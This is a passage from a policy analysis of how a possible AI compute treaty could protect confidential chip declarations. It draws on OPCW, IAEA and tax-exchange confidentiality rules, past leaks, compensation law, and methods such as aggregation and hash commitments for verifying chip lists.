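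A document carries the label of its most sensitive passage, so one customer's name can make a long declaration Highly Protected. If authors mark each paragraph with its own classification, staff can distribute the less sensitive parts separately.

During an inspection, the host state can classify information on the spot. If it does not, inspectors must apply the Highly Protected class to any sensitive confidential information they see. Suppose an inspector counting chips at Operator A's largest site notices a customer's name on a locked cage. The name has nothing to do with the count, so she may not write it down or mention it, even to her own team.

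Nobody can change the classification of information a state has supplied without that state's written consent, even when the information reappears in the OPCW's own documents. Other states that hold the information, and senior staff who use it, may request a change if they have a clear operational need, but the originating state can refuse. If the originating state wants a different classification, the OPCW must apply it.

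### Why the secrecy can outlast its purpose

A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state specifies when it expires. This default suits a street address better than a list of chips that will soon be out of date. A careful government would set the classification of its expansion plans to expire close to the expected announcement.

The Confidentiality Annex required a system that would ensure the "justified durability" of secrecy. Classification that lasts indefinitely by default does not seem to meet this requirement, since nobody has to justify keeping the label. The policy encourages reviews, and the Director-General may ask states to agree to declassify old records, but a state can keep its data classified forever by not answering.

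Declassified information does not automatically become public. Removing the label ends the special handling, but publication requires a separate decision. The Director-General may publish three kinds of unclassified information on his own authority:

- general information about the treaty's operation that contains nothing specific to any state
- facts about the organization itself, apart from security and personnel matters
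- information about a state that the state has asked or agreed to make public

He must refer requests for anything else to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, or to the Conference of all the members. OPCW (2008), a guide for national officials, adds that staff strictly control even unclassified data from states, and that the public can see none of it without the supplying state's consent. A historian who wanted the chip count of a site that Operator A had closed decades earlier would therefore need the state that supplied the figure to agree both to declassify it and to publish it.

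### Access inside the organization

OPCW staff receive access to confidential information on a need-to-know basis, meaning that their particular duties require it, and rank alone entitles no one to access. Each formal job description specifies the extent of that access. For Highly Protected material, a written authorization must define the access case by case. A state must receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory, but the policy gives the state no express veto.

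The OPCW must also record who has seen each confidential item and when. An employee normally needs a senior colleague's consent to copy a Highly Protected document, and every copy has a number. Files on individual facilities use codes instead of names where verification allows.

Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the following five years. The Annex also forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit. If an inspector who knows Operator A's floor plan left today, the Annex would still forbid her to describe it in 20 years, 15 years after her secrecy agreement expired.

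### Leaving sensitive papers at the site

The Confidentiality Annex allows photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one facility to stay locked up there, so that the OPCW does not take them away and risk losing them. In most inspections, the policy extends this option to all highly sensitive material that inspectors see only on site, including process data and customer lists. OPCW staff do not classify this material because it never enters the organization's files, but inspectors must protect it at least as carefully as Highly Protected information while they use it.

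Operator A could keep its wiring diagrams and the records of what each customer ran in a locked cabinet at its largest site. Inspectors would read them there, and the treaty body's files would contain only facts relevant to compliance. Someone who broke into the treaty body's computers would then learn that the site complied with the rules, but not who rented the chips.

The treaty body would no longer be able to consult the papers between visits, and the company would hold the evidence about itself. The treaty body would need a way to detect changes, such as a tamper-evident seal. For digital records, inspectors could take away a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code computed from it changes.

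### Classifying Operator A's record

The OPCW's criteria have never been applied to AI chips, so the classes below are judgements about how a reasonable official might apply those criteria. Inspectors could learn the fields that the MIRI register leaves out when they are on site, so the table includes those fields too.

| Field | Likely class | Reason | Case for a different class |
|---|---|---|---|
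| Chips per site | Protected | Rivals could estimate the company's capacity and plan around it | Restricted if public sources already allow a good estimate; Highly Protected if the site serves the military |
| Chip models | Restricted | They reveal purchases and the age of the equipment | Protected if the model helps a reader calculate the chip count |
| Serial numbers | Protected | Forged identities may substantially damage the tracking of chips | Highly Protected for a full list linked to sites; Restricted for a single number |
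| Power capacity | Restricted | An electricity supplier could use the figure in a negotiation | Protected if it reveals the chip count; unclassified if the grid operator publishes it |
| Exact location | Restricted | It helps an attacker or a foreign state that did not already have it | Unclassified if planning files show it; Highly Protected if it exposes a secret government tenant |
| Owners | Restricted | An unpopular backer could face criticism or pressure | Unclassified if a company register names them |
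| Customers | Highly Protected | A detailed customer list is one of the policy's own examples | Protected for a general breakdown by industry; unclassified for customers the company advertises |
| Expansion plans | Highly Protected | A rival could buy the land first | Protected for a rough forecast; unclassified after the announcement |

The chip count is difficult to classify separately from the other fields. If the power capacity and chip model of the largest site are both Restricted, anyone with access to both can calculate the count. The policy would require a higher class for an official memo containing the calculation, but it cannot stop readers from doing the calculation themselves. To protect the count, the government would have to give at least one of the other two fields the same class as the count.

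Officials could also reasonably disagree about how to classify the address. The criteria concern the damage that disclosure would cause, and disclosing an address that is already in a planning file would do little further damage, though a security service would stress that sabotage could do serious damage. A declaration listing every site in the country is more sensitive, so the government could sensibly mark the full list Protected even if it left most individual addresses unclassified.

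It is hard to say how much detail makes a customer list "detailed". The policy places a list of customers and the quantities sold to each in the top class. For Operator A, the closest equivalent would be a list of tenants with the number of chips each one rents. The policy places "less sensitive or more general information" about transactions in the middle class. A statement that banks use 30% of Operator A's chips would fit there, unless Operator A had only one bank as a customer.

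If a declaration contained only the fields in the MIRI register, the whole declaration would probably be classified as Protected. The United States already uses this classification for the information it declares about chemical facilities.

### The risk that states classify too much

Governments have good reason to choose too high a class, since this causes only some inconvenience, mostly for other people, while too low a class could permanently expose a secret. The OPCW's staff cannot correct an overly high classification themselves because the originating state has the final say.

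Some of the burden of classification falls on the people who move and store the documents. Under OPCW guidance, a government delivering a confidential document in 2008 had to make an appointment and send an accredited representative to a particular room at headquarters. Two staff members checked the representative's identity card and signed for the document. Email, ordinary post, couriers and non-secure fax did not meet the policy's standards. The procedure was the same for all three classes, so leaving harmless information unclassified saved the most work.

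The OPCW introduced a secure electronic channel in 2014, but by the end of 2017 only 47 of the 192 member states had registered users. In 2017, OPCW staff processed 1,046 declarations and other verification documents from member states, totaling 10,671 pages. A compute register would be much bulkier. At 50 serial numbers to a page, Operator A's 70,000 chips alone would fill 1,400 pages, or 13% of the OPCW's 2017 total, and the MIRI draft would require an update every quarter. Electronic files would eliminate the paper, but staff would still have to authorize and record access to them.

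Excessive secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether a treaty works. The 2017 summary lists seven states that had declared chemical weapons. It names six, including Albania, India and the United States, and calls the seventh "A State Party". According to a footnote, this state had asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information. Arms-control specialists have long identified it as South Korea, so the label mainly prevents the OPCW from acknowledging what outsiders already believe.

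Before the OPCW existed, Greco observed that the IAEA had a good record of protecting secrets, with only a few minor cases of alleged staff misconduct, but that more and more people were calling on it to publish details of its work. He concluded that very strict secrecy could weaken the confidence in arms-control treaties that transparency is supposed to create.

The OPCW's policy addresses the objection by limiting what a confidentiality label can do. A state may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation or to avoid demonstrating that it complies. Even the highest classification cannot stop the organization from giving other members information that the treaty requires it to share. The Director-General must also report every year on the volume of confidential information and the resources needed to protect it, so members can at least see the burden their classification choices create.

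These limits protect other governments much better than they protect the public. Citizens depend mainly on unclassified summaries, which can still be informative. According to the 2017 summary, inspectors had verified the destruction of 96.38% of declared chemical weapons, and 23 of 241 industry inspections had raised issues that needed further attention. But to learn how serious those issues were, an outsider would need the inspection reports, which the policy lists as an example of Protected material.

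The policy also does little to limit which class a state chooses. Although the Annex called for criteria "to be applied uniformly", two states can give the same type of facility different classes, and no one can overrule either. A compute treaty could set a standard class for each field and require a written reason for a higher one. It could also make labels expire after a fixed period unless the state renewed them. States could still protect an unusual site, but secrecy would no longer be indefinite by default.

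### Firms have no vote

Operator A would have no right under these rules to choose the class of its own data. Harm to companies counts under both of the policy's tests, but the government applies them. The government could mark the chip counts Restricted to save its officials work, even if the company thought a leak would seriously damage it. The Director-General could not raise the class without the government's written consent.

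The interests of the government and the company can also conflict in the other direction. Operator A might want to advertise that it runs the largest AI site in the region, while its government wants to hide the country's computing capacity. The OPCW's rules would not stop the company from publishing its own figure, but the treaty body could not confirm it to investors without the government's consent.

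Greco noticed in 1991 that the draft Annex did not mention proposals from companies about protecting their information. He doubted that it should, and suggested instead that states take companies' views into account where necessary. The final Annex still allows only the state and the Director-General to designate information as confidential.

The policy leaves most of this problem to national law, on the grounds that it governs the OPCW and its relations with states. During inspections, the facility's representatives join the inspectors and the host state in consultations about who may see what and how to treat confidential information. But the state still decides how the information is classified, and if information leaks, the Director-General's investigators consult only those industry representatives whom a state has nominated.

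A national compute statute could let Operator A propose a confidentiality class for each field when it files its report, and require officials to explain in writing if they choose a lower one. The company would have a say but no veto, because a veto would create the same risk of delay as a hearing before each declaration. The government would still send the declaration on time, whether or not officials accepted the proposed class. If the company later persuaded officials that its chip counts deserved more protection, the government could request the higher class, and the treaty body would have to apply it under rules like the OPCW's.

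## Which states see the data, and what happens after a leak

Even if Operator A's government gives the company's chip counts the strictest confidentiality classification, a rival state might still see them, because the treaty's access rules determine which states receive the data. These rules differ widely across existing regimes. The OPCW passes declarations to its member states, while the IAEA keeps most of what it learns inside the agency. Tax authorities send data directly to each other and can stop sending it to a partner that fails to protect it.

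### Declarations that every member may read

Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, members routinely receive the data they need to be sure others are complying, including initial and annual declarations. The OPCW's policy treats every member as having an "unquestionable need to know", so a state does not have to explain its interest, staff do not have to approve each transfer, and the declaring state cannot block it.

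If a compute treaty copied these rules and used the fields in the MIRI draft, a rival government would therefore see Operator A's sites, as would every other member state. With the OPCW's 2017 membership, 191 foreign governments could hold the addresses and chip counts.

The OPCW shares only some of its information with members. A member that wants other confidential information for a particular purpose, such as clearing up a suspicion, generally needs clearance from the Director-General or a senior delegate and the agreement of the state concerned. Inspection reports contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff can make them less sensitive before sending them to other members. If a compute register followed these rules, a rival state would learn that the largest site held 40,000 chips, but not what an inspector had noticed on a customer's cage.

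Governments that receive declarations may use them only in connection with their rights and duties under the treaty, and must protect them at least as well as comparable national secrets. If asked, they must explain how they handle the information and name the people who have received it. These answers would help an investigator after a leak but would do little against quiet misuse. If an intelligence officer copied Operator A's address onto a list of sabotage targets, nobody outside her service would know.

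Negotiators considered a narrower rule for biological weapons. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, reproduced a draft protocol under which declarations would have circulated "on a reciprocal basis", which suggests that a state had to file its own declaration to see the others. Reciprocity would have excluded a state that declared nothing, but not one that filed a false declaration. The draft also let a state veto the clearance of an individual employee by objecting in writing within 30 days, whereas the OPCW only has to give notice of a clearance. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, and it never came into force.

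### Declarations that stay inside the agency

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. Under paragraph 5, the IAEA may not "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" the information it obtains, with limited exceptions. It may give specific information to staff who need it for safeguards work and to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, but only as far as the agency's task requires. The Board may also publish summaries if the states directly concerned agree.

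Under this rule, a rival state would not normally see data on Operator A's sites, but it might if it had a seat on the Board and the agency reported a problem at one of them. The agency's restricted reports on Iran have given quantities of enriched uranium and described work at named plants, and news agencies have often quoted them within hours. The rule therefore protects a state less once it is under suspicion.

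American nuclear companies can also try to keep information out of the IAEA's files. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lets them ask that particular information not be physically sent to the IAEA. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees, inspectors can examine it in the United States instead. The Commission considers the harm to the company's competitive position, the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets. The company has to invoke this rule specifically, because a decision to withhold a document from the American public does not necessarily keep it from the IAEA. Operator A could use a similar rule for its wiring diagrams.

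*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes applying the nuclear approach to AI hardware. Data-centre operators or developers would send a central authority a confidential inventory of their chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such an inventory.

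### What states lose when they cannot compare

Suppose a rival's satellites spot an unfamiliar data centre with cooling equipment for about 30 megawatts. Under the OPCW's rules, the rival's analysts could check the declaration, see that no declared site matched, and ask for an explanation. Under the IAEA's rules, they could not check whether the site had been declared. They would have to give the agency their images, which might reveal how good the satellites are, and the agency might still be unable to tell them.

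The IAEA makes up for part of this loss by doing the comparison itself. According to Krawec, it checks each state's reports against what inspectors collect and against other information, including open sources and facts that states volunteer about each other. An internal database gathers news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries.

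States have passed intelligence to the IAEA in serious cases. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and in February 1993 the agency's Board looked at American satellite photographs of two suspected North Korean waste sites. States can therefore share intelligence with the agency even if it does not share declarations with their intelligence services. But a state has to trust the agency to notice when the intelligence contradicts a declaration, and the MIRI draft assumes that Washington and Beijing would not trust it to do so.

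The chemical treaty offers only weak evidence that sharing leads to better enforcement. Any member that distrusts a declaration can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection", but no member is known to have done so. Members may settle their doubts privately, or they may rarely check the declarations against other evidence. Only a few governments have the satellites and analysts to check a list of data centres, so sending the list to every member would expose it much more widely while adding little checking.

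A compute treaty could let members ask limited questions instead. A state that had seen the unfamiliar building could ask whether any declared site lay within five kilometres of it, and the treaty body would answer yes or no. The treaty body would have to record and limit these questions, or a patient government could ask enough of them to locate every site on the register. Each question would still reveal where the state was looking.

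### Partners that can stop sending

More than 100 jurisdictions exchange information every year about bank accounts held by each other's residents. They follow the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2014. A bank reports to its own tax authority, which sends the details to the tax authority where the account holder lives, and no central body collects the data.

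Each authority chooses its partners and may suspend one by written notice for significant non-compliance, including poor protection of the data. Experts from the Global Forum, an international body that oversees tax transparency, assess whether countries can keep the information safe. A country that fails the assessment can still send data to others while receiving none.

Under such a system, a rival state could see Operator A's sites only if Operator A's government had accepted it as a partner. Even then, the rival would receive only entries linked to its own territory, because a tax authority receives data about its own residents. If Operator A were an American company with a site in Malaysia, Malaysia would report that site to Washington, but neither country would report it to Beijing.

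Tax exchange therefore helps a government supervise its own companies abroad, but it would not let China count the chips in the United States. If a treaty used pairwise exchange for verification, each government would have to send its whole declaration to its rivals. The right to suspend exchanges would then become dangerous, because a government with an undeclared cluster could stop sending data by claiming that a rival's computers were insecure. Independent assessments like the Global Forum's would make that pretext harder to sustain.

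In July 2019, a hacker offered Bulgarian journalists files taken from the country's National Revenue Agency. The EU's Court of Justice later put the number of people affected at more than six million, including foreigners, in a country of about seven million. The agency also received bank-account data from abroad, and the leak gave the countries that sent it reason to suspend exchange. Switzerland sent Bulgaria no such data in that autumn's exchange, on the ground that the country did not yet meet the requirements for confidentiality and data security.

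In 2021 the EU changed its tax cooperation rules to let a member state immediately suspend information exchange with another that has suffered a data breach. Suspension cannot recover stolen data, but it limits further losses and gives the breached authority a reason to repair its systems. Under a compute treaty, the equivalent would be withholding the next quarterly update.

Bulgaria's data-protection regulator fined the agency 5.1 million leva, about €2.6 million, and several hundred people sued for compensation. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-340/21 that fear of future misuse can count as damage, and that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. These remedies are strong, but they come from a law that protects people's personal data, so Operator A could not use it to claim compensation for a leak of its chip counts.

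### Espionage at the OPCW

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their hired car was parked there with equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks. The OPCW was then dealing with two cases that mattered to Russia: the nerve-agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Netherlands expelled the men the same day and made the case public in October. Russia denied wrongdoing.

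The Dutch government said it had disrupted the operation before the officers could break in, so no data is known to have been stolen. Russia belonged to the OPCW and could already receive other members' declarations, so the officers were presumably after something that membership did not give them, such as investigation files. Giving rivals the declarations would therefore not remove their reasons to attack a treaty body.

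The OPCW also relied on its host country for protection. The four men were caught by Dutch intelligence officers, who had British help and the legal power to act outside the building. A body that held the addresses of the world's largest AI clusters would need a host with a capable security service, and members would have to trust that service not to take the data for its own use. The men's punishment was light. They had travelled on diplomatic passports, and by the time the United States charged them in October 2018, they were back in Russia.

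### Iran and the IAEA in 2025

In June 2025 Iranian media published documents that Iran said its agents had taken from Israel. The reports alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel then killed. No independent body is known to have confirmed the allegation. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has rejected Iranian claims that the agency is biased.

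A few days earlier, in its report of 31 May, the agency had stated that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said on 9 June that the matter went back several years. Unlike Iran's allegation, the agency's is a formal finding, but the agency was a party to the dispute and no court has tested its evidence.

On 12 June the Board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left in early July. Iranian leaders complained about leaks, the Board's resolution and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, so the break should not be attributed to the leak allegation alone.

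An accusation like Iran's can harm a treaty body even without proof, partly because secrecy makes it hard to answer. To show that no employee had passed on a name, the IAEA would have to disclose who had read which file, and even those records would not rule out that someone had revealed the name in conversation. If a saboteur struck Operator A's largest site, the operator's government could easily blame the inspectors who knew the address, and they would have trouble clearing themselves.

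### The leaked Douma assessment

The best-documented breach at the OPCW came from its own staff. An OPCW team had investigated the attack of 7 April 2018 in Douma, Syria, which killed dozens of people. Its final report, released on 1 March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. In May, a website run by a group that disputed official accounts of the war published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders from the scene. The assessment challenged the view that the cylinders had fallen from the air.

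The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes the inquiry that followed. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. They found that "Inspector A" had asked university professors to study the cylinders after the team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive containing documents and images in the top confidentiality class, though he claimed it held only public material. He also sent the professors drafts from a personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

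"Inspector B" had left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing highly protected information about the case with its staff. The investigators called both men's breaches deliberate and serious. Both men refused to cooperate, and Inspector A would not name the people he had shared the assessment with. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had given it to the website, and after about seven months the OPCW still could not identify who had.

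The secrecy agreements the men had signed did not prevent any of this. The OPCW responded by requiring all staff to complete training and submit an annual statement acknowledging the rules. It also began comparing its policy with those of six other international organizations. Whether an inspector could copy a site plan onto a USB drive would matter more to Operator A than these measures.

OPCW (2020) includes questions about the inquiry that Syria, the country under investigation, submitted that April and wanted published. The OPCW also censured the two former inspectors. One of them, Brendan Whelan, challenged the decision at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Whelan (2026) reports that after six years the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction and pay damages.

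Whelan presents himself as a whistleblower who challenged a cover-up. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) confirms that the OPCW has to compensate him, but argues that his supporters are using an employment ruling to revive claims that rebels staged the attack, despite abundant evidence against those claims. The ruling concerns how an employer punished an inspector and does not decide who attacked Douma. The reversal shows that a treaty body can lose even a case it considered serious and well documented, but it does not show that every one of the inquiry's findings was wrong.

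Inspectors under a compute treaty will also disagree about evidence. If an inspector believed that her superiors had ignored a hidden cluster, strict secrecy rules would force her to stay silent or break them, unless the treaty gave her a protected way to raise her objection with the member states.

### How the OPCW handles a breach

If a competitor starts quoting the number of chips that each of Operator A's tenants rents, and Operator A suspects that an inspector leaked the figures, it cannot force the treaty body to investigate. Under the OPCW's rules, the Director-General must open an investigation if a member state alleges a breach or if known facts support a reasonable belief that someone has violated the secrecy rules. Operator A would need to persuade its government to complain, preferably with details of what leaked, when, where, and what damage it did.

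The investigation begins with a preliminary review. If the evidence is strong enough to suggest a violation, the Director-General may restrict the employee's duties and access to information, stop her pay or suspend her. If the suspected breach affects a state's interests, he must tell the Executive Council that an investigation is under way. Investigators interview staff and consult the states concerned. If they have not finished after three months, the Director-General should normally issue a progress report.

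Those directly involved, including the accused employee and the state that complained, receive the full final report. Any other member can ask for a version without the confidential details. Both versions must include an assessment of how serious the breach was, taking into account whether the person acted deliberately, what damage followed and who gained. Operator A has no right of its own to either version, although it may be the only party that lost money.

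The Director-General then disciplines serving staff under the organization's employment rules. He can sanction former staff without a recommendation from the disciplinary committee. The sanctions for former staff are a written censure, a ban on future employment at the OPCW, the loss of financial entitlements such as money in the staff provident fund, or a combination of these. A censure would do little to deter an inspector whom a competitor had paid well for a customer list.

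Criminal prosecution is possible only if the Director-General waives immunity, the legal protection that normally stops national courts from trying international officials for acts in their official role. He may consider a waiver only for a serious breach, after the investigation has established who was responsible and that damage resulted. Member states should then take legal action as far as they can, but each decides case by case whether its courts have jurisdiction. If the suspect lives in a state outside the treaty, the OPCW can only encourage that state to act.

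If a government leaks the data, it must help the Director-General investigate, explain how it handled the information and take appropriate legal action against those responsible. The Director-General may also bring the matter to the Executive Council. A government that ordered the leak would be investigating itself, and the policy sets no fixed penalty for states.

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission can hear disputes over a breach between a member state and the organization, or between two member states that agree to use it. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the five regional groups. They serve in a personal capacity and may hold no other post in the OPCW. They first try to mediate, and if that fails they write a report with non-binding recommendations. They can issue a binding decision only if the dispute is between two states that have agreed to accept one.

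The Commission has probably never decided a real dispute. OPCW (2016) stated that nobody had called on it since its creation in 1997. According to the OPCW, the Commission's members held a simulated exercise in 2018 to be ready "if called upon". The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) describes another mock case. The lack of cases could mean that breaches affecting states are rare, that governments prefer to settle them quietly, or that governments see little use in a body whose reports are not binding.

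None of these steps would compensate Operator A for its loss. Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the organization is not liable for breaches by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation to national law or separate agreements. This rule is understandable, because states fund the OPCW and would otherwise be insuring each other's companies. The draft biological weapons protocol would have gone a little further by expressly letting a state open a dispute over a leak that had damaged one of its companies. Negotiators were also still considering a clause allowing the organization's own immunity to be waived.

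### Compensation from the firm's own government

Congress partly closed this gap for American companies in the 1998 act that implements the chemical weapons treaty. Under section 6713 of Title 22, a company can claim compensation from the US government if the action of an OPCW employee or an American official amounts to a taking of its property. The government cannot use sovereign immunity, which normally protects a state from lawsuits, as a defence.

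If a compute statute copied the section and an inspector sold Operator A's customer list, the company would proceed as follows:

1. It would notify the national authority for the treaty at least a year before suing. The year would not count toward any deadline for filing the claim.
2. During that year the government would seek redress through diplomacy and the treaty's own procedures.
3. If this failed, the company would sue in the Court of Federal Claims. It would have to present enough evidence to support a finding that an act or omission by the treaty body's staff had exposed its proprietary information.
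4. The government would then have to disprove the claim.

The court would consider how valuable and significant the information was, whether others could already obtain it, and how far it rested on patents or trade secrets. It would also consider whether similar technology had appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The customer list would do well on these criteria, but a site address that appears in planning files would not, even if a saboteur had used it. The company could bring an ordinary damages claim for harm from sabotage in a federal district court, where it would have to prove negligence or some other legal wrong.

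Shifting the burden of proof helps a company that cannot see the treaty body's access records. The company still has to connect the loss to the inspectors, which can be difficult. The Douma investigators could not establish who had given the assessment to the website, even with access to the organization's emails. Because the section covers omissions, Operator A could also argue that poor security let hackers take its data.

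The section gives a company much less recourse if the leak comes from a foreign ministry. The company can sue the US government only over an act or omission by an American official or a member of the treaty body's staff. It may also sue a foreign person or business that obtained its property, but only if the information came through a wrong committed by an American official or an inspector. If a clerk in another member's capital sold Operator A's declaration, the company would probably have no claim under this section.

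Congress intended to recover the money from those responsible. If the United States has to pay because of a foreign inspector's conduct, it must sanction the inspector for at least ten years, with measures such as freezing assets and banning loans from American banks. An inspector who wilfully leaked the information is also barred from entering the country, as are the inspector's spouse and minor children. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak loses American arms sales, most American aid and landing rights for its airlines for at least five years. Full repayment can end the sanctions on people and states, and the President can waive those on states for national-security reasons.

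Such penalties might deter a small country from recruiting an inspector. They would be much less credible against China, because a president who wanted to save an AI treaty would have a strong reason to use the waiver. Operator A's compensation would not depend on that decision, since its claim is against its own government. A compute statute could extend the same claim to leaks by foreign governments that received the declaration. The US government would then have to compensate Operator A if a recipient leaked its data, so it would have a financial reason to check the recipient's safeguards before sending the data.

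## How much detail a treaty body needs

After the breaches at the OPCW, Operator A could reasonably want its government to send a treaty body no data. That would prevent leaks from the treaty body, but a hacker could still steal the data from the government, as one did from Bulgaria's tax agency. The treaty body would also be unable to tell whether a country has 100,000 AI chips or 200,000, so the other members would have to rely on their spies or demand more intrusive inspections.

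How much data inspectors need depends on what the treaty limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, considers a cap on the computing power that each party owns. To check it, inspectors need declarations of who owns the large clusters and a way to search for undeclared ones, but they do not need to know what the chips are doing. A rule about which models developers may train requires far more data, because inspectors need evidence about the training code, the training data and the finished models.

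### Three ways to send less

Minimisation means collecting and transferring only the data that a stated check requires. Under a cap on chips, Operator A's customer list and expansion plans would not be sent abroad, because neither helps anyone count chips, so no leak abroad could expose them. The disadvantage is that the treaty body cannot answer questions nobody foresaw. If developers later found a way to train one model over slower links between sites, a treaty body whose register left out those links could not tell which operators' sites could be used together.

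Aggregation, or sending only totals, hides addresses, serial numbers and usually the size of each firm. But inspectors cannot tell from a total which sites to visit. If a government declares 100,000 chips and the true number is 105,000, they will not notice the difference unless they have a reliable count from another source.

In a cryptographic commitment, the firm gives the treaty body a short code computed from a file. The code does not reveal the file's contents, but the firm can later use it to prove that it has not changed the file. Inspectors can check only what they ask to see, and the rest stays secret.

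### How a national total can expose a firm

Even a national total can reveal a firm's approximate holdings to a competitor. Suppose a country has three operators: A with 70,000 chips, B with 25,000 and C with 5,000. The government publishes only the total of 100,000. Operator B subtracts its own chips and learns that its two competitors hold 75,000 between them. If it guesses that A holds all of these, it overestimates A's holdings by only 5,000 chips, or about 7%.

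Statistical offices use the p-percent rule to catch such cases. An office chooses a percentage, p, and withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. If T is the total, x₁ the largest figure and x₂ the second largest, the office withholds the total when:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side, here 5,000, is the combined holdings of all firms except the two largest. If it were zero, the second-largest firm could calculate the largest firm's figure exactly. If p is 10, the right side is 7,000 and the office withholds the total. If p is 5, the right side is 3,500 and the office publishes the total. Offices generally keep p secret, because a reader who knew it could narrow the estimate further.

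The rule is based on the second-largest firm because that firm can make the best estimate. If Operator C did the same subtraction, it would get 95,000, which is 36% too high.

The p-percent rule assumes that firms know little about each other. If Operator B already knew Operator C's holdings to within 20%, or 1,000 chips, it could calculate Operator A's to within about 1.4%. The stricter pq rule allows for such knowledge by adding a second percentage, q, for how closely outsiders can already estimate any firm's figure. It would suit data centres better, since competitors can make rough estimates from planning files and satellite images.

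Repeated totals also reveal changes. If Operator B had bought no chips and the total rose to 115,000 in the next quarter, Operator B would know that a competitor had added 15,000. Building work at one of Operator A's sites would suggest that the competitor was Operator A.

A statistical office can decide not to publish a total, but a government cannot withhold its total from a treaty body that exists to receive it. The risk depends on who reads the declaration. A rival state that owned Operator B could do the subtraction as soon as it received its copy. Rounding the total to the nearest 50,000 would make the subtraction much less useful, but it would also hide an undeclared cluster of 20,000 chips.

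### Committing to a list without sending it

A firm can let inspectors check a long list while showing them very little of it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, describe the general method: a state commits to many pieces of data, and the other side picks a very small fraction to see. For Operator A's chips, it could work as follows:

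1. Operator A makes a list with one entry for each chip, giving its serial number, model and site. It adds a long random number to every entry. Without these numbers, an outsider could guess what an entry said, compute the code for the guess and see whether it matched.
2. A hash function turns each entry into a short code, or fingerprint. The company's software then combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single fingerprint represents the whole list.
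3. Operator A gives the treaty body this final fingerprint and the number of entries, 70,000. The list stays at home.
4. Later, inspectors draw 150 entries at random, using a method the company cannot predict.
5. Operator A reveals those entries with their random numbers and, for each one, up to 17 other fingerprints from the pairing process. The inspectors recompute the final fingerprint. If the company has altered an entry, the result will not match.
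6. The inspectors visit the sites and look for the 150 chips.

Suppose 2% of the entries are false because the chips are somewhere else. The chance that all 150 checks land on true entries is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. They need to see only 0.2% of the list. A company with 700,000 chips would need no more checks than Operator A, because the result depends on the share of false entries and barely on the length of the list.

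Small-scale cheating is much harder to catch. If only 0.2% of the entries were false, 150 checks would have about a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 1,500 checks to reach 95%. In Operator A's case, 0.2% is 140 chips, almost nine times the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft. A treaty with such a low threshold would need far more checks than one that covered only clusters of thousands of chips.

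The sample also reveals where its 150 chips are, as well as their serial numbers. On average, 86 of the chips would be at Operator A's largest site, 43 at the next largest and 21 at the smallest. Since the inspectors know that the list has 70,000 entries, they could usually estimate the largest site's holdings to within about 5,500 chips. They would also learn all three addresses. The commitment therefore keeps nearly all the serial numbers secret, but it does little to hide where the chips are or roughly how many each site has.

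A matching fingerprint proves only that the list has not changed since the company filed it. Checking whether the list was true when filed requires inspecting the building, and a determined smuggler can deceive inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors obtain the names and credentials of company representatives in advance, test whether the equipment works and check the stickers for tampering.

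Inspectors would also have to check all three of Operator A's sites at about the same time. Otherwise, the company could truck the same servers from one site to the next.

### Chips that are missing from the list

If Operator A has another 10,000 chips in a warehouse and leaves them off the list, all 150 checks will still succeed. So would 70,000 checks, because inspectors can only draw entries that are on the list. Harack and colleagues describe this as a general problem in verification, because a state can easily show that something it has declared exists but has great difficulty showing that there is nothing else.

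To find chips that a company has left off its list, inspectors have to start from something other than that list. At a declared site, they can pick a chip from the racks and ask the company for its entry. This would expose unlisted chips at declared sites, but not those in an undeclared warehouse.

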